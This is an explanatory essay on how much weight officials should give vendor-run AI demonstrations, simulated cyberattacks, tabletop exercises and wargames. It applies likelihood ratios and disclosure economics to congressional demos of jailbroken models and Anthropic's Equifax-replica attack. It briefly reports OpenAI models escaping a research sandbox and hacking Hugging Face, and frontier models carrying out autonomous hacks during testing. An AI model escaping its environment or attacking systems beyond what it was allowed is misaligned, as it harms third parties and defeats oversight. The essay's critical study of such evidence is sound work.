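# How much weight vendor-run demonstrations and tabletop exercises should carry in AI risk policy

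## What vendor-run demonstrations and exercises are, and why they need weighing

AI companies and cybersecurity firms often show legislators and government officials what AI systems can do. At some of these events the audience watches a system find a software flaw or answer a dangerous question. At others, officials and executives talk through an invented crisis. The companies involved are usually vendors that sell AI or security products, so they have a commercial stake in the policy under discussion. Officials who attend then have to decide how much the event should change what they believe.

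In April 2026, members and staff of the House Homeland Security Committee saw a demonstration of "jailbroken" models, which no longer refuse dangerous requests, and heard classified briefings from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. In May they watched Anthropic demonstrate its Mythos model, and in July some of them played a wargame. Representative August Pfluger called the April demonstration "very scary". An impression like that is evidence of something, but working out what it shows takes some effort.

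### The kinds of event

Five terms recur in this area, and people often use one where they mean another.

| Term | What happens | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Live demonstration | An AI system does something in front of an audience, in real time or on video | An existence proof: evidence that something can happen at least once, with no information on how often |
| Simulated attack | An AI system, or a person using one, attacks a test target that someone built for the purpose | A result against that target, which may not carry over to a defended network |
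| Tabletop exercise | Participants talk through their response to an invented crisis | Gaps in plans, confusion over who does what, new working contacts |
| Wargame | The decisions of players, or of an opponent, change what happens next | Insight into how people choose, and what their choices might provoke |
| Independent evaluation | A body that does not sell the system designs, runs and reports a test of it | A measured success rate, ideally beside what people manage without the system |

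The word "exercise" covers events of very different strength. The World Health Organization's *Simulation Exercise Manual* (2017), a guide for health ministries and their partners, describes four types in rising order of effort. A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in an informal, low-stress setting. It lasts three to eight hours, a third of which goes to the debrief. The facilitator moves the story along with injects, which are scripted pieces of new information. In a drill, participants practise a single operation repeatedly. In a functional exercise, an organisation responds to a simulated event under time pressure, and several parts of its plan have to work together. In a full-scale exercise, people and equipment go into the field. According to WHO's electronic manual, full-scale exercises are typically large, run for several days and involve several agencies.

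The tabletop ranks lowest of the four exercise types, and it is the only one an organisation can hold without a response plan. Participants take up problems one at a time and neither use nor test any operational system. In matching exercise types to the stages of preparedness, WHO lists tabletops for planning, organising, training and corrective action, but not for evaluation. It lists evaluation as a use for the other three types, which are drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises.

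If an official is told that "the exercise showed that hospitals could not cope", and the exercise was a tabletop, the official should treat the finding as expert opinion. The participants said they expected hospitals not to cope, but nobody tested a hospital. They may well have been right, and they may have known a great deal about hospitals.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed for Congress how the Pentagon uses wargames. Its report, *Defense Analysis* (2023), follows the military in defining wargames as representations of conflict or competition in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. GAO treats the tabletop exercise as one form of wargame, but it is more useful here to separate the two. In a simple tabletop, the next scripted event arrives whatever the participants have said, whereas in a wargame somebody has to decide what follows from each move.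 That process, called adjudication, gives the organiser an extra way to shape the outcome.

A participant can tell which kind of event it is by asking whether the players' decisions changed what happened next. The event's name doesn't settle this, because the same event can go by both names. DiMolfetta (2026), *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, uses "war game" in its headline and "tabletop exercise" in its summary for the same July congressional event.

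### What organisers stand to gain or lose

A vendor's most obvious interest in a demonstration is commercial. A security firm sells protection against the threat it demonstrates, and an AI company that alarms an audience with its model also advertises the model's power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of marketing its Mythos model this way, as Neowin reported in *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI is one of Anthropic's main competitors and had its own cyber model to release, so Altman's accusation also had a commercial motive.

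The government is also a customer for AI companies. Axios reported that when OpenAI and Anthropic briefed committee staff in April, both were also working with federal agencies to give them access to the companies' models. A committee aide told CyberScoop that the Mythos demonstration had reinforced the urgency of letting federal agencies "access and deploy the most advanced U.S. models". The aide may be right, but that conclusion would also suit a company hoping for federal contracts.

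A vendor may also want rules that burden its rivals more than itself. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, has repeatedly accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made a similar charge after Anthropic published an account of a largely automated cyberattack and a senator responded by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun complained that questionable studies were being used to shut out open models, which anyone can download and run.

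Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to such charges in August 2026. He said the company tries to favour proposals that slow down frontier developers and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules it had backed exempted companies below a threshold of revenue or training cost, or applied only to the most capable models. An official can check this by reading the bills. The reply answers LeCun's point less well, because a large company that gives away its best model would still fall under the rules.

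All of these stakes give a vendor reasons to make AI look dangerous, or at least formidable, but other stakes give it reasons to reassure. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that in December 2026 House Democrats signalled that they would investigate AI firms and seek new regulation, after frontier models carried out autonomous hacks during testing. A company facing that prospect has good reason to show lawmakers that its systems are under control.

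Demonstrations meant to reassure are much older than AI. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board was moving spent nuclear fuel by rail in strong steel containers called flasks, and the public did not like it. The board wanted to go on moving the fuel, and it arranged for a diesel train to hit a flask at a hundred miles an hour in front of television cameras. Millions of people saw the crash. In *Crash!*, Collins and Pinch (2002) quote the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, saying of anyone who still doubted that "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

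Companies have a further reason to reassure people after something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later described a two-week pause in parts of its training, closer monitoring and tighter test environments. The public had good reason to want that information, and publishing it also let OpenAI present itself as already dealing with the problem. Yet Kahn reports that, in the same account, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model called Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under the company's safety framework.

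A company can have reasons to overstate some AI risks and understate others. It may want lawmakers to think that AI is dangerous in the hands of criminals or foreign states but safe in its own. Officials therefore cannot correct for commercial interest by discounting every vendor's claims by the same amount. Some claims may need to be adjusted upward, and for others the vendor's interest may not matter much.

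A host with nothing to sell can still have other interests in a demonstration. NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security, gave the April demonstration of jailbroken models. It concealed the models' names and had no product to promote, but a centre that studies how terrorists use new technology needs officials to keep thinking the subject is important. The House Homeland Security Committee had political interests as well. The session was open to all House members, but the committee publicised it in *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (2026) with the line "House Republicans see inside the adversary's playbook".

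Agencies may also want a particular result. In April 2026 the U.S. Army hosted a tabletop exercise at the Pentagon for 14 senior cybersecurity executives from companies including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. A nonprofit, the Special Competitive Studies Project, helped design and moderate it. According to the Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, the stated aim was to speed up adoption of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An exercise with that aim and with vendors as the players seems unlikely to produce advice to delay adoption.

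Think tanks need funders and attention, and campaign groups need support for their bills. Defense officials told GAO that some of the Pentagon's own wargaming teams might slant results to spare a sponsor embarrassment or match what senior leaders expected. Even for routine public-health exercises, WHO advises organisers to use publicity to build support for preparedness work.

### Degrees of vendor involvement

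Press releases and news reports describe a vendor's part in an event in phrases that sound alike and mean different things.

In a vendor-run event, the vendor chooses the task, operates the system and explains the result. The Mythos demonstration was vendor-run because Anthropic executives gave it, according to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026).

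*Hosting* can mean much less, sometimes only the loan of a room. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal AI tabletop exercise with industry in June 2024 at a Microsoft building in Virginia. CISA announced at the time that a public-private partnership it had set up led the session. When CISA later announced a playbook that drew on two such exercises, it described them as "hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI". Someone who read only the later announcement could easily conclude that the two companies had written the exercises.

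GAO distinguishes a wargame's sponsor, which wants a question answered and generally funds the work, from its provider, which designs and runs the game. A sponsor can choose a convenient question. A provider that hopes for another contract has a financial reason to give the sponsor a welcome answer, a worry that defense officials raised about contractors. Contractors told GAO that they keep their wargaming staff separate from the part of the business that deals with acquisitions.

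Contractors can also use wargames to influence officials. Officials at one military command told GAO that a wargame conducted by an aerospace contractor left them wondering how far the contractor was using it to suggest that they buy systems it also sold. Asking only who paid for the game would not have revealed this possible bias.

Vendor involvement is hardest to see when the vendor *supplies the claims* on which an event rests. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) does not name a vendor as host of the July 2026 wargame, and a think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, developed the AI agent that played the adversary. But the premise was that China might obtain "Mythos-level" AI, and Representative Michael McCaul, who led the members taking part, told them that the committee had received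 extensive briefings on AI capabilities, "Anthropic in particular". If Anthropic had overstated what Mythos could do, the error could have entered the premise, and nothing the players did would have exposed it.

### Evidential weight

The weight of a piece of evidence is how much it should change the probability someone assigns to a claim. It is usually measured by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A large ratio should raise belief in the claim a good deal, while a ratio close to one should leave it roughly unchanged, however vivid the evidence.

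Suppose someone selling a used car claims it is reliable and offers a test drive. The seller has warmed up the engine and picks ten minutes of flat, quiet road. A reliable car would run smoothly on that route, but so would most unreliable ones, so the buyer learns little from a smooth drive, even if the seller is honest. Passing an inspection by the buyer's own mechanic would be stronger evidence, because an unreliable car would probably fail. If the car stalls on the seller's route, that is strong evidence against it, because a reliable car would hardly ever stall there.

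A vendor's stake affects the second half of the ratio, because an organiser who controls the conditions can make an impressive result likely even when the claim is false. As with the stalled car, an admission that hurts the vendor deserves more weight than a boast, provided that it really does hurt. It is unclear whether OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra hurt the company. Kahn reports that some of its largest training runs were still on hold while it put new controls in place, but with the rating OpenAI also told the world that it had built something powerful.

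How much a demonstration proves depends as much on the wording of the claim as on who organised it. At the April demonstration, the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. This is close to conclusive evidence that some available models will answer such questions, because a model with working safeguards would have refused. It told little to members who already knew that such models existed.

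The same three seconds are very weak evidence that the answers would help a kidnapper succeed. A model can produce a fluent, confident plan even if the plan is bad or a search engine would have turned up the same advice. Testing the claim would require comparing what someone could do with the model against a baseline of what the same person could do without it. Politico's account of the session, which the House Homeland Security Committee republished, mentions no such comparison.

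## Reading a live demonstration or simulated attack

The weight a demonstration deserves depends on the claim it is used to support, so an official should write that claim down before judging the demonstration, and if possible before attending. An official who waits until afterwards can easily settle on whatever claim fits the most impressive moment.

House members who attended the April 2026 demonstration of jailbroken models made claims of very different strength. In the Politico account that the House Homeland Security Committee republished, Representative Gabe Evans described asking such a model how to make a nuclear bomb, and said that models without safeguards "gave answers to all of those things". He was reporting what he had watched. Representative Andy Ogles went much further in a video that the committee's Republicans released, saying that people could use the software to "destroy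 lives and build weapons of mass destruction", according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The session could not have shown that, since nobody there built anything.

A usable claim states who does what, with which tools, against what kind of target, and how often it works. "AI can hack companies" specifies none of these. A claim that someone could test and find false would be "A criminal with ordinary IT skills and a model that anyone can buy could steal customer records from a company that keeps its software up to date, in at least one attempt out of ten." Staff can send the presenter a draft claim like this and ask whether the event will support it. If the presenter says it will support only a weaker claim, the official learns this before seeing anything alarming.

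### Six claims of rising strength

| Claim | Example: an AI attack on a company's network | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It can happen once | A model broke into a network and copied files | One genuine run, with a full record |
| It happens at a known rate | The model succeeds in about four attempts out of ten | Many runs, with the failures counted |
| A realistic attacker could do it | Criminals could get the same result with the skills, money and tools they have | Tests with people of that skill, with and without the AI system |
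| It would work on defended targets | The attack would succeed against up-to-date software and staff who watch for intruders | Runs against defended networks, or real incidents |
| It would cause serious harm | Such thefts would do much more damage than thefts already do | Records of past attacks, and an estimate of how many more to expect |
| A given policy would reduce that harm | Compulsory testing before release would prevent some of the thefts | Evidence of how companies and attackers respond to such a rule |

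A demonstration by itself shows only that the system succeeded at least once. An audience could see the same success from a system that works nearly every time or from one that failed 200 times in rehearsal. Any claim based on the demonstration should also specify the conditions, including which model was used, what tools it had, and which network it broke into.

A demonstration can still be very useful as an existence proof. Anyone who believed the thing was impossible should drop that belief after one genuine case, even without statistics. A low success rate may not be much comfort, because an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once. But a session that presents the demonstrated result alongside a policy recommendation is a problem if it makes accepting the result feel like accepting the policy.

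### The Equifax-style attack shown to House members in July 2025

In 2017 intruders got into the credit-reporting company Equifax through a publicly known software flaw that the company had not fixed. The breach affected the information of almost 147 million Americans. Eight years later Anthropic showed House members a simulated attack on a copy of Equifax's network.

This took place at a roundtable on 22 July 2025. Three weeks earlier, the House Oversight Committee (2025) had advertised demonstrations from three companies at the event. The other two were Knightscope, which makes security robots, and Fiddler AI.

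Much of the detail comes from Citizen Portal's *Anthropic shows simulated Equifax-style cyberattack to illustrate AI dual‑use risks* (2025), an AI-generated summary with a warning that it may contain mistakes. It seems to contain at least one, because it calls the chair "Hayes" while the committee's notice names Nancy Mace. MeriTalk's *Congress Urged to Prep for Fast Approaching AI Robots* confirms that Kevin Troy spoke for Anthropic's frontier red team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities. A research paper confirms the main technical details. The running time, the cost and most of Troy's quoted words come only from the AI-generated summary, so readers should check them against the committee's video before relying on them.

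By that account, Troy said Anthropic and researchers from Carnegie Mellon University had built a close replica of the Equifax network. He showed how an AI model with added software tools could probe the network, exploit its weaknesses and copy data out. On whether Anthropic's model, Claude, could do this by itself, Troy said "no, not out of the box". When a member asked how long the attack had taken, he said the video was sped up and the real run took "well under an hour" and cost about ten cents in model usage fees. When members asked who would have access to the toolkit, he said it had taken substantial research and development and the public could not easily use it.

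The admission deserves some credit, since a presenter who only wanted to alarm the room would have left it out. But Anthropic lost little by making it, because the researchers had already published the same finding and Troy used it to argue that the danger rises sharply when someone combines a model with the right tools.

The ten cents is the cost of one more run for someone who already has the toolkit. It leaves out the pay of the people who wrote the toolkit and built the network, so a member could easily mistake it for the full cost of a cyberattack.

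#### The research behind the video

Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, built ten test networks of 25 to 50 computers each, basing two on real breaches, including the one at Equifax. They first had three models attack by writing their own commands, with five trials per model on each network. No model achieved everything it was told to do in any of the 150 trials. One trial produced a single file out of 25, and the rest produced nothing.

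The researchers then gave models the toolkit, called Incalmo. With it, a model only had to choose a broad task, such as scanning a network or copying data out. Conventional software that the researchers had written turned the choice into working commands and tracked what the attack had found. With this help, models achieved at least part of the goal on nine of the ten networks and all of it on five.

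The toolkit mattered more than the size of the model. Smaller models with the toolkit succeeded fully on five networks, while larger models without it succeeded fully on none. When the researchers removed the part that turned tasks into commands, no model completed even part of a goal. The July video was therefore evidence about a general-purpose model and specialist attack software working together, and viewers could not have told how much each contributed.

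A rule that covers only the most powerful models could miss much of the risk if the added software provides most of the attack capability. A later test supports this concern. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, the consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models by how far each could get through an intrusion unaided. It then gave attack software to a model ranked 15th, which matched the leader.

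The demonstration also used a favorable network. According to Anthropic's own summary of the research, every model tested with Incalmo succeeded at least partly on the Equifax replica. Results were mixed on the invented networks, which included layouts common in business. Anthropic had an innocent reason to show the Equifax case, since lawmakers have heard of Equifax. But a lawmaker who saw only that network had no way of knowing about the five that the models never fully compromised.

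Anthropic's summary lists other limits. The networks had no active defences, the attacks relied on known flaws, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. Someone would have to add new tools to threaten real networks. Brian Singer, who led the research, was unsure whether current defences would stop such an attack, according to SC Media's *Automated cyberattacks possible with LLMs, study finds*. Together, the video and the paper support the second claim for these ten networks. They don't establish that a realistic attacker could do the same, or that the attack would work on a defended target.

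News coverage left out some of these conditions. SecurityInfoWatch's *Carnegie Mellon Study Finds LLMs Capable of Autonomous Cyberattack Execution* (2025) began by reporting that models could attack "enterprise-grade network environments without human intervention". This is accurate in the sense that nobody typed commands during the runs. But people had written the software that carried out the attacks, and "enterprise-grade" suggests defences that the networks did not have.

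#### The policy and business points

After the video, the discussion turned to testing models before release, using AI agents to defend networks, and keeping development of the most advanced models in the United States. Troy called for public-private bodies to do the testing. He also mentioned Anthropic's Defense Department award of up to $200 million and a product for classified government work. MeriTalk reports that he thinks AI could well amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" by 2027. Knightscope's chief executive used his part of the session to recommend the company's robots to federal agencies (Citizen Portal, *Knightscope pitches autonomous security robots to federal agencies*, 2025).

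The simulated attack lends a little support to one of these points, that models should be tested together with added tools, because the testers found a danger they would have missed by examining the model alone. It has no bearing on where companies should develop AI or on what will exist in 2027. Whether a member believes the video need not determine whether they support the policies.

#### How long the admission lasted

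The answer "No, not out of the box" was out of date within months. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an Anthropic post about a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which copied all the simulated personal data out of the Equifax replica using only standard, freely available tools. Anthropic reported that it did this in two of five trials, and that without the toolkit it succeeded on only a minority of the networks. Later models went further. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that Claude Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to and gave it access.

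A genuine success remains proof that the attack is possible. A failure applies only to the model and tools tested, so an official who records one should date it. Anyone who concluded in July 2025 that AI models needed special software to carry out such an attack would have been giving bad advice if they were still repeating it in January 2026.

### Questions to ask about any demonstration

| Question | What a bad answer looks like |
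|---|---|
| How many attempts did it take? | "It worked", or a count of the successes alone |
| What help did people give? | "It was fully autonomous", with nothing about the tools, instructions and information people supplied beforehand |
| Who chose the target? | The presenter did, after finding out which targets the system could beat |
| Were there defenders? | "It was a realistic network", although nobody was watching for intruders |
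| Was the video edited? | "Only for length", with no offer of the full recording |
| What could the same person do without the AI? | "Nobody could do this before", with no test to back it up |

After a bad answer, the official should treat the event as an existence proof at most, or perhaps as less if the doubt is about editing, though the claim may still be true. "I don't know, but I can find out by Friday" is a good reply.

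In October 2016 Tesla published a film of a car driving itself. Its opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. In January 2023 Reuters reported testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of Autopilot software, that the car had followed a route Tesla had mapped in advance and that drivers had taken control during practice runs. A test car also hit a fence while the company was trying to film it parking itself. Elluswamy said that Tesla had meant to show what it could build, not what customers could buy at the time. Viewers could have learned most of this in 2016 if Tesla had honestly answered questions about attempts, human help and the choice of route.

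In December 2023 Google released a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with someone in real time about drawings and objects on a table. Google later confirmed that it had given the model still images and written prompts. The description under the video disclosed that Google had cut delays and shortened the model's answers, but a viewer who read it would still not have guessed that the live conversation had never taken place.

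In both cases the company had a working system, but it could do only part of what viewers thought they saw. Demonstrations that overstate a real system are probably more common than outright fakes, and harder to spot. Anthropic's sped-up video is a smaller problem because Troy told members it was sped up. For a simulated attack, staff can ask for the log, the computer's record of every command, and pass it to a specialist.

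A presenter who can state an exact rule for limiting human help has thought about the problem. Singer and colleagues' own tests contain a good example. Besides testing models acting alone, they tried PentestGPT, a tool that suggests steps for a person to carry out. The researchers ran only the specific commands that the tool gave them. If it gave none, they asked once more, and if it still gave none, they ended the trial.

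Simulations of famous breaches are harder to interpret because the model may have learned about the breach in training. Anthropic attributed Sonnet 4.5's success partly to the model recognising the Equifax flaw immediately, without looking it up. The result is still evidence of risk, since a criminal could use the same knowledge against any company that has not fixed the flaw, but it is a poorer guide to how the model would perform on a network nobody has written about. A presenter can address this by having an outsider build the target and keep it secret until the demonstration.

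Studies of this kind normally leave out defenders, and Singer and colleagues say that earlier ones did the same. An official therefore has no reason to suspect a trick when a test has no defenders. But the result applies to networks that nobody is defending, and the official should add that qualification to the claim.

### The missing baseline in April 2026

Presenters with no product to sell can also leave the last question in the table unanswered, as the research centre NCITE did in April 2026. In its own account of the session, NCITE (2026) reports that members and students asked the models about attacks, explosives and other violence and got detailed answers.

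For its one comparison, NCITE asked a model with safeguards and a model without them to plan an attack on the celebrations in Washington for America's 250th anniversary. The first refused, and the second gave step-by-step instructions. This shows that safeguards change how a model responds, but after a refusal an attacker can still use a search engine, read a book or ask somebody.

The committee liked the session enough to ask for another. On 1 September 2026, visitors tried seven laptop stations. NCITE (2026) reports that a congressional staffer obtained a plan for a terrorist attack and then typed, "Should I do this?" The model replied, "Yes, you should." Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, which funds NCITE, said that "seeing is believing" and that typing the questions oneself was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson".

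Allende is probably right about the effect on members, which is a reason to interpret the demonstrations carefully. Few visitors could have judged whether the bomb instructions were correct or whether a plan would have got past the police. NCITE's accounts of the two sessions do not mention an expert grading the answers.

The demonstration was still good evidence for some visitors. Representative Don Bacon had not known that such models existed, and he was right to change his mind about that. Sam Hunter, who helps lead NCITE's work on the subject, said that members were generally surprised by how easy the models were to obtain. A count of available models is better evidence of that than a demonstration. NPR found that Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

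The right baseline depends on the claim. If the worry is that models give people dangerous knowledge, the natural comparison is a search engine. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing safeguards, told NPR that an AI model is much like a search engine. He has an obvious interest in that view, but a fair comparison could show whether he is right.

Hunter told NPR that he worried more about the way these chatbots encourage people. A suitable baseline for that might be the encouragement a lonely person can already find in extremist chat rooms. Search results would be the wrong baseline, since a search engine does not praise anyone's plan to build a bomb. Secrecy is a third possible advantage, because a model that runs on someone's own computer leaves no record with an AI company. Comparing only the quality of the answers would miss this.

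NCITE could have produced a rough baseline in the same room by giving half the visitors a search engine for the same ten minutes, then having a specialist grade everyone's results without knowing which tool each visitor had used.

*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports a pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. To measure uplift, it ran equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference. About a third of the answers would have helped someone build a weapon or plan a mass killing, and gave more than that person could have found through a web search. This more thorough test is much better evidence than a three-second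 demonstration on a laptop, and it counts against the view that these models are only search engines.

The pilot has its own limits. Tech Against Terrorism chose the requests, designed the grading and is now arguing for more testing of this kind. The pilot graded only text, and nobody tried to carry out a plan with or without a model's help. The two models without safeguards complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. But according to the article, removing safeguards can make a model perform worse, so the models that comply most often are not necessarily the most useful to an attacker.

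The article also reports more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths. These cases provide evidence about actual attackers, which no demonstration can. But they also lack a baseline, because a count of plots that involved AI cannot show how many would have failed without it.

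## Allowing for the organiser's choices

An organiser can weaken the evidence without saying anything false by choosing which attempt to show or which target to attack. An official can estimate how much weaker the evidence is with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

The rule is simplest with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent gives odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. Revising them takes one multiplication:

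*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves. Odds of 3 become 3/4, or 75 percent.

### One success out of how many attempts

Suppose an AI system is either strong and breaks into a certain kind of network in 60 percent of attempts, or weak and succeeds in 5 percent. An official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is strong. The vendor announces that it will make one attempt, makes it in front of the audience, and succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12, so the odds that the system is strong rise from 0.25 to 3, and the official should now put the chance at 75 percent.

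Now suppose the vendor can make 20 attempts in private and show a recording of one success. The audience sees the same thing as before. A weak system fails all 20 times with probability 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, so it produces at least one success about 64 percent of the time. A strong system almost always produces one. The ratio therefore falls to 1/0.64, or about 1.6, and the official's estimate should rise only from 20 percent to about 28 percent.

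For any number of attempts N, the ratio is

*(1 − 0.40^N) / (1 − 0.95^N)*

| Private attempts available | Chance that a weak system supplies a success | Likelihood ratio | Official's probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12 | 75% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.6 | 28% |
| 100 | 99% | 1.0 | 20% |

Usually the official doesn't know which row applies. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the vendor made one attempt, and otherwise suspects 20, should end up at 59 percent instead of 75. Someone who thinks one attempt and 20 are equally likely should end up at 37 percent. Even a modest doubt about the number of attempts therefore weakens the evidence considerably, and the vendor could easily resolve it by disclosing the number.

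The same arithmetic applies when a vendor wants its system to look harmless. The vendor could make 20 attempts and show the official one failure. Even the strong system fails 40 percent of the time, so it would almost certainly fail at least once in 20 attempts, and seeing one failure should leave the official's estimate at 20 percent.

Reporting all 20 attempts corrects most of this problem and gives the official much more evidence than a clip does. Each success then multiplies the odds that the system is strong by 12, and each failure multiplies them by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. A report of one success and 19 failures is more than a million times likelier from the weak system than from the strong one, although the vendor could have cut an impressive video from the same attempts. Five successes would lower the official's probability that the system is strong to 13 percent, and six would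 raise it to 80 percent.

The ratios in the millions come from the example's assumptions. A real system might succeed a quarter of the time, and 20 attempts on the same flaw may all succeed or all fail for the same reason. Even with full reporting, the vendor still chose the network and the tools, and decided when to start counting.

An official who can ask only one question should probably ask which attempt was the first to succeed. In this example, the ratio is 12 if the first success came on the first attempt, about 2 if it came on the third, and 0.9 if it came on the fourth, where the success is slight evidence against the system being strong.

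### Private testing on an AI leaderboard

AI companies have had this kind of choice on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site ranks models by these votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

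The highest of several noisy scores will on average be too high, even if all the versions are equally good. To test this on the live site, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the gap was due to chance, and a company could have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

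These are single pairs, so they show that the effect exists but not how large it usually is. The simulations don't settle the size either. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, and at about 50 points from twenty in another.

Some of the gap between the two larger versions may have been real. Testing several versions helps customers if the company releases the best one, but the researchers found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. A legislator watching a demonstration has the same problem if the presenter uses a version, or a set of tools, that nobody outside the company will ever use.

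Extra private versions also brought a company more of the public's requests, which it could use for training. When the researchers trained a model on a mixture that was 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. A vendor that rehearses on its demonstration network may get a similar boost that an audience could not detect. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper that draws on these findings, concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. The same criticism can be made of a demonstration to non-specialists at a hearing.

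Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. Cohere would probably gain from the reforms they proposed, such as publishing every score and limiting private versions to perhaps three at a time. The duplicate-model test deserves more trust than the proposals because another company could repeat it.

### When silence counts against the vendor

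A vendor may decline to say how many attempts it made. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued for treating such silence as bad news.

Suppose five vendors each hold an auditor's certificate of their product's success rate. The rates are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent, and buyers want a high one. If nobody publishes, buyers assume each product has the average rate of 50, so the vendors with 90 and 70 publish. Buyers now know that the silent vendors average 30, so the vendor with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the vendor with 30 also publishes. Only the vendor with 10 is still silent, and buyers can infer that its rate is the lowest.

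Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (2008) opens *What the Seller Won't Tell You* by asking readers to imagine they are investors watching a company that is selling shares give, among other things, "an impressive demonstration of its new technology". A legislator at a vendor's demonstration is in a similar position.

The argument holds only under conditions that are often not met. Publishing has to be easy, and the audience has to be able to verify what the vendor publishes. The audience also has to know that the vendor has the information. Otherwise, a vendor that counted its attempts can pretend that it didn't and has no number to publish. Somebody also has to notice that the information is missing, which is hard for a visitor who has never seen a demonstration.

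The unravelling argument also assumes that the sender knows what the audience wants to hear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out the argument and then covers the case where the sender does not know. AI vendors are often in that position. A high success rate at hacking might win a defence contract but also prompt a new law, so a company could have reason to withhold a high number or a low one. An official who hears nothing can conclude that the vendor preferred silence, but may not be able to tell whether the hidden number is high or low.

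Staff can create some of the missing conditions themselves. They can first ask the vendor in writing whether a record of all the attempts exists, and request it only after the vendor confirms that it does. A refusal at that point is much more informative than a vague answer given in person.

### An honest report of a convenient test

Full and truthful reporting does not protect the audience from a test that the organiser designed to persuade. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants convictions and chooses how to investigate, but the law requires him to report everything he finds.

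Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. A perfect investigation would lead the judge to convict only those 30. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates all the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, which is another 30 people. The likelihood ratio of an incriminating result is 1/(3/7), or 7/3. This raises the odds of guilt from 3/7 to 1, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts 60 people, half of them innocent.

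The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she reasons correctly. Without an investigation, she would have acquitted everyone and been right 70 times. She is still right 70 times with this one, in 40 acquittals and 30 convictions, so only the prosecutor has benefited.

Suppose a committee will act once its members think a danger more likely than not. A vendor can persuade them by choosing a test network that a dangerous model always breaks into and a harmless one breaks into fairly often, even if its log of the attempts is complete and accurate. Staff should therefore ask how often a model without the alleged ability would pass the same test. A vendor that has never tested such a model does not know how much its own demonstration proves.

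Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little more information would help the judge once she has seen an incriminating result. An official whom a demonstration has barely persuaded is in the same position, and should get a second test, even a small one, from someone else before acting.

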